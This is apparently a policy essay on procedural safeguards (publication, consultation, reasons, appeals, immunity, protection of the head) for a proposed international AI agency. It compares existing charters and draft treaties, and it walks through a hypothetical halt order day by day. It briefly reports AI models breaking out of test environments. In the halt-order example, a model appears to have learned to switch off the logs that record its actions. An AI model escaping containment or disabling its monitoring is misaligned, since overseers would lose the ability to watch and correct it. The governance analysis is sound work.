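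Several European governments declined to join. France objected that the charter went beyond Gaza and raised questions about the principles of the UN. In an internal analysis that Reuters reported in January 2026, the EU's diplomatic service objected to the concentration of powers in the chairman's hands and considered this a problem for the EU's own legal order. The objection about the legal order is largely about Europe's constitutional rules, but the one about the chairman's powers applies to any member, because a government that accepts the charter also accepts whatever the chairman later decides it means.

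### Few powers, and powers in one office

WAICO has a more conventional structure. Its members choose the chairperson, and a two-thirds majority can decide without the host country's agreement. Its weakness as a model is that it has little power to keep in check. If it acquires real influence over standards or money, its members could add procedures through the Council's rules, by the same vote as any other decision. They would be wise to do so early, before companies and governments have something to lose, as happened in the UN carbon market.

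Members of the Board of Peace who wanted an independent auditor or a complaints office would need the chairman's approval. They would also need unanimous agreement to write one into the charter's chapters on governance or finance. Residents of the places the Board administers have no vote, though they have the most reason to want such a check.

The two charters fit Kingsbury's account fairly well, though two cases cannot establish a trend and the founders had very different purposes. Neither the Chinese nor the American government seems to have felt much need to advertise hearings, reasons for decisions or independent review to attract members. Countries joined for access to technology, good relations with a powerful state or influence over Gaza's future. Each charter needed only three states to enter into force, so the founders did not have to win over governments that might have insisted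 on stronger procedures.

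## Writing the duties into the charter of an international AI agency

WAICO can train officials and coordinate standards, but none of its known functions would let it order a company to stop training a model. Several researchers and governments want an international agency with stronger powers, and some want it to be able to stop a training run. They have described what the agency should control in far more detail than how anyone could challenge its decisions. The agency does not exist yet, so its founders could still write the four duties into its charter.

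### Who has proposed an agency

Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, and Anka Reuel, a computer scientist, want a "global, neutral, non-profit International Agency for AI". José Ignacio Hernández, a Venezuelan professor of administrative law, quotes them in The Regulatory Review's *A Global Administrative Law for an Era of AI* and adds that such an agency would need an effective global administrative law. He proposes three steps towards one. First, lawyers would compare national systems and identify their shared principles, such as reason-giving, due process and proportionality. Governments and civil society would then cooperate through non-binding instruments. Finally, governments would create an agency with power to make rules and decide cases, which Hernández considers the hardest step.

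Shared principles would help, but they are very general. Governments that agree on "due process" have not settled who can appeal, how quickly or for what fee. The 2021 rules for the UN carbon market left those questions open, and the body whose decisions could be appealed then answered them itself.

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, has proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modeled on the IAEA. Hernández cites him for the view that traditional legal institutions can solve some of the new problems AI causes.

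Political leaders took up the idea in September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of test environments. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wrote that voluntary self-regulation by companies was "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, similarly argued that governments had dealt with global risks such as nuclear weapons before and now had to do the same for AI.

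On September 21, leaders from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint statement led by Finland and Norway on frontier models, the most capable AI models. The leaders asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. They wanted companies to have transparent safety protocols and accept independent evaluation, but did not ask for anything similar from the new institution.

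Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a UN framework convention a few days later. He also wanted an institution to do for AI some of what the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union do in their fields, as Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. He thought it "too late to call for a halt" to AI development, but wanted ways to intervene when autonomous systems misbehave. A framework convention sets out principles and institutions and leaves most details to later talks. The UN carbon markets grew out of such a convention and had no working appeal process until 2024. Singapore's approach would therefore work better if the convention itself contained the main procedural duties.

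In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, had already signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format, and the developers promised to have ways of shutting models down, even during training. The declaration leaves supervision to national authorities.

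### What the draft treaties provide

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that considers AI developers unlikely to make superintelligence safe in time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ basic arithmetic operations, a limit that some existing models exceed. Training runs are the computations that produce or improve a model. Those of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. A technical body under a Director-General would apply the rules, supervised by an Executive Council whose only members at first would be the United States and China.

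| Matter | What the draft provides | What its articles on governance and training leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a run | American and Chinese inspectors must both agree in writing, and either can refuse | A duty to explain a refusal |
| Pausing a run | The technical body can order a pause if it sees "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors" | A definition of "worrisome", a time limit and an appeal |
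| Unauthorized work beyond the limits | It "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence" | A way for the developer to rebut this |
| Urgent changes to the limits | The Director-General can make them at once, but they lapse after 30 days without the Council's approval | Consultation, even afterward |
| The Director-General | Serves four years, renewable once, and the Council "can recall" the holder | Grounds for recall and a hearing |

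A developer would have one informal route of appeal. Each member of the Council can veto the technical body's decisions, so an American or Chinese company could ask its own government to veto a pause. A French or South Korean company would have this option only if its government had joined the Council. People on the UN terrorism list similarly depended on their governments' influence in 2002.

An earlier draft, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allows the agency to publish information but does not require it to. Under *Article XIII*, the agency "may share detailed information with Parties or the public" if its Director-General thinks this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. The Director-General might never use this power. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes its drafters as "not well-versed in international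 law" and offers the text only as an illustration, so they may not have considered some of these procedures.

The disputes clause in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an older proposal to cap computing power, covers only disputes between governments. The governments would settle these "by negotiation or by other peaceful means of the parties' choice". A company or a citizens' group could not start such a negotiation.

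### Publication with narrow exceptions

The charter could require the agency to publish its rules, decisions, accounts and votes, except where publication would cause specific kinds of harm. Development banks offer the best precedent, because their access-to-information policies were associated with better projects when people could appeal a refusal to someone independent. An AI agency would need a similarly independent official with clearance to read the withheld documents.

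The main difficulty is that knowledge about AI can itself be dangerous. A short account of a new training method might be enough for a competitor to copy it, whereas a nuclear inspector can describe an enrichment plant in general terms without supplying any uranium. Tests also become less useful once they are public, because developers can train models to pass them. The agency would therefore have good reasons to withhold many technical details, but it would also be tempted to withhold embarrassing ones.

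The exceptions should therefore cover particular information, such as a model's code or the questions in a test, and expire unless the agency renews them. The charter should not copy the OPCW's rule that a government can make its information confidential simply by designating it so, because AI companies with that right could hide a failed safety test. The Paris signatories' promise to publish "non-sensitive" findings has the same weakness, since it leaves open who decides what is sensitive.

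### Consultation with an emergency route

For ordinary rules, the agency could follow the American practice of notice and comment. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) stresses that an AI regulator would have to revise its definitions and licensing criteria often, which American procedure can slow down. American law already exempts some rules from public comment, such as those on an agency's internal organization. The international agency would also need an exception for emergencies.

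The 30-day limit that Scher and colleagues put on urgent changes is a good starting point, but their draft lets the Council make such a change permanent without consulting anyone. The charter could instead let the agency act immediately but require it to open a consultation the same week. The emergency rule would lapse after perhaps 90 days unless the agency had answered the comments. The charter would also have to stop the agency from reissuing an expired rule under a new name.

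Unequal participation would be harder to prevent. Banks and other businesses wrote most of the comments on the Basel Committee's capital rules, and AI companies would have an even greater advantage if they alone knew what their models could do. The charter could set aside money for poorer governments and independent researchers to take part, as Codex did with its trust fund. Some draft rules would be too dangerous to publish in full, because a rule that prohibits a line of research has to describe it. The agency could show those drafts to a standing group of cleared outside experts, though this would be a much narrower consultation.

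### Reasons and secret evidence

A United States government order in June 2026 shows why reasons matter. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the government told Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, three days after the company released one of them to the public. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding, and it never published the order or stated its legal basis.

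Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company had an obvious commercial interest in this argument, and the government may have had good evidence that it could not share, so outsiders cannot tell which side was right.

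An AI agency's charter could require written reasons for every decision about a particular developer or government, including a summary of any secret evidence. Under a rule like the one in the 2013 Kadi judgment, reviewers would disregard any evidence that the agency withheld from both them and the developer, which would give the agency a reason to write useful summaries.

A summary may have to be vague to protect a source, and then the developer can't answer it. A company told only that "a government has warned us about your security" wouldn't know what to rebut, but telling it that "someone copied files from your Oslo office in March" might expose an informant. The reviewers would have to decide case by case whether a summary was specific enough.

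### The review panel

A review panel needs rules on who can complain, how closely the panel looks, how long it takes and what it can order.

Developers should have standing to challenge a refusal or a halt. But if only developers can appeal, the agency will be challenged only when it is strict. The UN carbon market under the Paris Agreement is a precedent for appeals against approvals. Evidence on AI suggests that leniency is a real danger. Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI and found that in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 he kept, nobody had stopped the system.

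Almost anyone could claim that a dangerous model threatens them, so a right of appeal for all affected people might overwhelm the panel. It would be better to let any member state challenge an approval, along with an independent public advocate who could take up complaints from researchers, citizens' groups and company employees. Other businesses may need standing too. Perez wants authorities to be able to order interruptions at the infrastructure level, and an order to shut down a data center could cut off customers who had nothing to do with the dangerous model. Unlike the carbon market, the agency should not charge fees that such people cannot afford.

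**Standard of review.** Semenya's case showed how little a reviewer can achieve by looking only for extreme errors. The UN Ombudsperson's test, whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the restriction today, would suit an AI agency better. The panel would need technical experts to apply it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) offers a way to reduce their work. It proposes that courts trust national agencies that use AI to make decisions more if technical experts have audited their systems. People could still win by pointing to a specific flaw that the audit missed. Outside auditors could similarly check an AI agency's tests every year, so that in an urgent case the panel would mainly have to decide whether inspectors had used the tests properly.

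A review as long as the Ombudsperson's would come too late to help a company with thousands of idle chips, while the carbon market's 14 days may be too short to examine a decision properly. A two-stage review would work better, in which one panel member could take a quick look within days and the full panel could rule within about three weeks.

**Remedies.** The panel could send a decision back with instructions. Like the Ombudsperson's recommendations, its ruling could take effect by default, unless the Council voted openly to overrule it.

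Safety orders should stay in force during a review, just as the IAEA's Board can require Iran to act urgently even during an arbitration. The panel could narrow an order in the meantime, for instance by letting a developer study a model but not train it further.

A national regulator would probably deliver the agency's orders, so a company might also sue in its own country. The agency could not entirely prevent such suits, but courts that apply the equivalent protection test would be more likely to defer to a credible panel.

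### Immunity and claims

An AI agency would need protection from hostile lawsuits. Its charter could grant immunity from national courts for injury claims on the condition that the agency submits those claims to an independent tribunal, so that injured people would have a hearing that the cholera victims in Haiti did not get.

Leaks would probably lead to the largest claims. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a developer must give the technical body supervised access to all its training code and data for any run that needs approval. The draft limits copying and bars inspectors from taking data away, but one dishonest inspector could still cause enormous losses. The OPCW's treaty exempts the organization from liability for such breaches, and an AI agency would struggle to get companies to cooperate on those terms.

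The main difficulty with compensation is that a stolen frontier model could be worth more than the agency's annual budget. A cap on awards and a reserve funded by members would make the risk manageable, though a large developer might recover only part of its loss. Mistaken halts need a separate rule, because the agency might hesitate when stopping mattered most if it had to compensate developers for every halt that later proved unnecessary. The charter could require compensation only when the agency had acted in bad faith or ignored obvious evidence.

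### Protecting the agency's head

An official who can stop a national champion from training its next model will make powerful enemies, as José Bustani did at the OPCW. The charter therefore needs the safeguards that would have helped him: a list of grounds for removal, an independent hearing and a voting rule that counts abstentions as votes against dismissal.

The draft by Scher and colleagues gives the Director-General one accidental protection, because its Council acts by consensus and so presumably neither the United States nor China could recall the Director-General alone. But either could refuse to renew the appointment or withhold its contribution to the budget, which only Council members fund. A single term of six or seven years would remove the need to please them to win renewal. A reserve fund would give the agency some time if a member stopped paying.

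Strong protection makes it harder to remove a director who is merely bad at the job, and an incompetent director of this agency could do serious damage. The charter could let the Council suspend the director on full pay for a month, with a deputy in charge, while an independent panel hears the case. Members might still threaten the director with suspension, so the panel should be able to end a suspension early.

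### A halt order, day by day

In the following hypothetical case, a developer is training a large model under a permit from the agency, whose inspectors regularly test saved copies of the model.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A test suggests that the model has learned to switch off the logs that record its actions. The agency orders a halt that night. Its one-page notice names the legal power, the general risk and the records the developer must keep. The developer saves the model and stops the run. |
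| 1 | A senior official who had no part in the order confirms it. Without this, it would have lapsed. |
| 3 | The agency sends written reasons, a summary of the test and the conditions for resuming. |
| 4 | The developer requests a review. It blames a faulty software update for the missing logs. |
| 6 | One panel member keeps the halt in force but lets the developer run its own tests on the saved model. |
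| 14 | Three panel members hear both sides. A cleared expert acting for the developer has seen the full test. |
| 20 | The panel finds that the halt was justified on day 0, but that the evidence now points to the software update. It sends the decision back. |
| 23 | The agency lets training resume with a separate logging system. |
| 60 | The panel publishes its ruling without the details of the test. |

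The developer gets no hearing before the halt, because a model that was evading its monitors might do harm during the delay. The confirmation on day 1 is a weak substitute for a hearing, since one official will often support another's decision. It mainly protects against a careless order.

Even this fast procedure might be too slow. The American restrictions on Anthropic's models ended after 19 days, so a similar dispute would be over before the panel ruled. The decision on day 6 therefore matters a great deal, though the panel member making it would have only the agency's reasons and the developer's first reply. Holding the full hearing much earlier would not necessarily help, because engineers may need a week or more to find out what went wrong.

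Secrecy causes a different problem. The agency will not show the engineers the test because they could then train the model to pass it, but they are the people most likely to know that the update had changed the logs. The cleared expert understands the test but cannot discuss it with them. The panel could let the expert ask them approved questions, such as which programs had changed that week. This would help in the invented case, but it might fail if the explanation depended on a detail nobody thought to ask about.

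The panel might also have remained unsure on day 20. Wrongly extending a halt costs money and delays useful work, but wrongly allowing a dangerous model could cause irreversible harm. This is a good reason to give the agency the benefit of the doubt at first, though the review would be worthless if the agency always had it. The charter could require more evidence as time passes. Reasonable suspicion would be enough on day 0, the agency would need credible evidence by day 20, and a halt would end after 90 days unless the agency renewed it with fresh reasons.

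The conditions for resuming matter because existing law mostly omits them. Perez surveyed forty AI laws and other instruments and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. None of them fully specified what to preserve or when the system could restart. The example also assumes that the developer can stop its model. In the incidents Perez studied involving AI agents, which act on their own in the world, the technical means of stopping the agents were missing more often than the legal authority to do so. An agency would therefore have to check the shutdown mechanism before it approved a training run.

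### Would the great powers agree?

Neither the United States nor China signed the Finnish and Norwegian statement or the Paris Declaration. Their disagreements over AI had grown that summer, as the title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) indicates. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their proposed agreement does not yet exist. Governments reluctant to create an agency may be even less willing to let a panel overrule it.

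*America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), suggests that a shared sense of danger might be enough to get rivals to negotiate. It also describes a proposal for a lighter global compact, with common definitions of extreme risks, minimum safeguards and ways to respond together. Such a compact would be easier to accept and need fewer procedures, but it might not be able to stop anyone.

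If China and the United States wanted an agency with real powers, each would have a selfish reason to accept some of the duties. Under the draft, a Chinese inspector could block an American company's training run without explanation, and an American inspector could do the same to a Chinese company. Both governments would want written reasons and a neutral place to contest a refusal. They would probably insist on keeping the final word, as the permanent members of the Security Council did when they accepted the Ombudsperson. The founders could allow this and still require both countries to agree before the agency's Council overruled the panel.

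### Would companies use appeals to delay?

Companies with large legal departments can use any procedure to their advantage, as Philip Morris tried to do against Australia's cigarette law. But delay helps a company only if it can continue the disputed activity in the meantime. An AI developer under a halt order would want a quick decision, because its chips would stand idle until the panel ruled.

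The danger is greater with general rules. A developer could challenge every new limit on computing power, overwhelm the panel with technical reports and hope to make the agency more cautious about setting new limits. The charter could keep new rules in force during a challenge, restrict the length of submissions and make companies pay the costs of baseless appeals. These measures would not stop lobbying, which companies can do without a review panel. Appeals at least require companies to put their arguments in writing, so that the agency and other parties can answer them.

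### Could powerful members still capture the agency?

Review would do little to restrain members who control the agency's money and appointments. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body can exempt activities that the Director-General considers safe, and only a Council member can veto an exemption. The United States and China could therefore agree to exempt each other's projects while stopping everyone else's, and a court case would hardly deter them.

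The founders could make capture more difficult. If any member state could challenge an exemption, smaller countries could expose the arrangement. The whole membership could elect the panel for long terms, so that the Council did not choose its own judges. The agency would also need to limit how soon its officials could take jobs with AI developers, because companies can capture a regulator too, and they have most of the expertise. These measures would not rule out capture, so small countries that doubt the good faith of the largest members should not join simply because the charter contains a well-designed appeal process.

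### What if the agency should not exist?

Some opponents would reject even a perfectly fair agency. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", although they think the present course is riskier. An organization that monitors large collections of chips and restricts research could be used for repression, and people might be slower to notice this if the organization had a respectable review panel. Others may worry that an agency would be too weak to prevent a disaster but would reassure the public that someone was in charge.

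Whether the agency should exist depends on how dangerous advanced AI is and whether less drastic measures would work. Procedural duties cannot settle that question. But without an agency, national governments could still halt AI systems, as the American government did in June 2026 under an unpublished order. A national government acting alone need not explain itself to users abroad, so an agency with a duty to give reasons could be an improvement for them.

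The founders could also make the agency temporary. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely only in 1995. An AI agency's charter could expire after ten years unless national parliaments renewed it, and they could use the panel's published rulings to help them decide. An expiry date would make long-term inspections harder to plan, and a few governments might demand concessions in exchange for renewal. But it would also require the agency's supporters to justify it again after people had seen how it used its powers.
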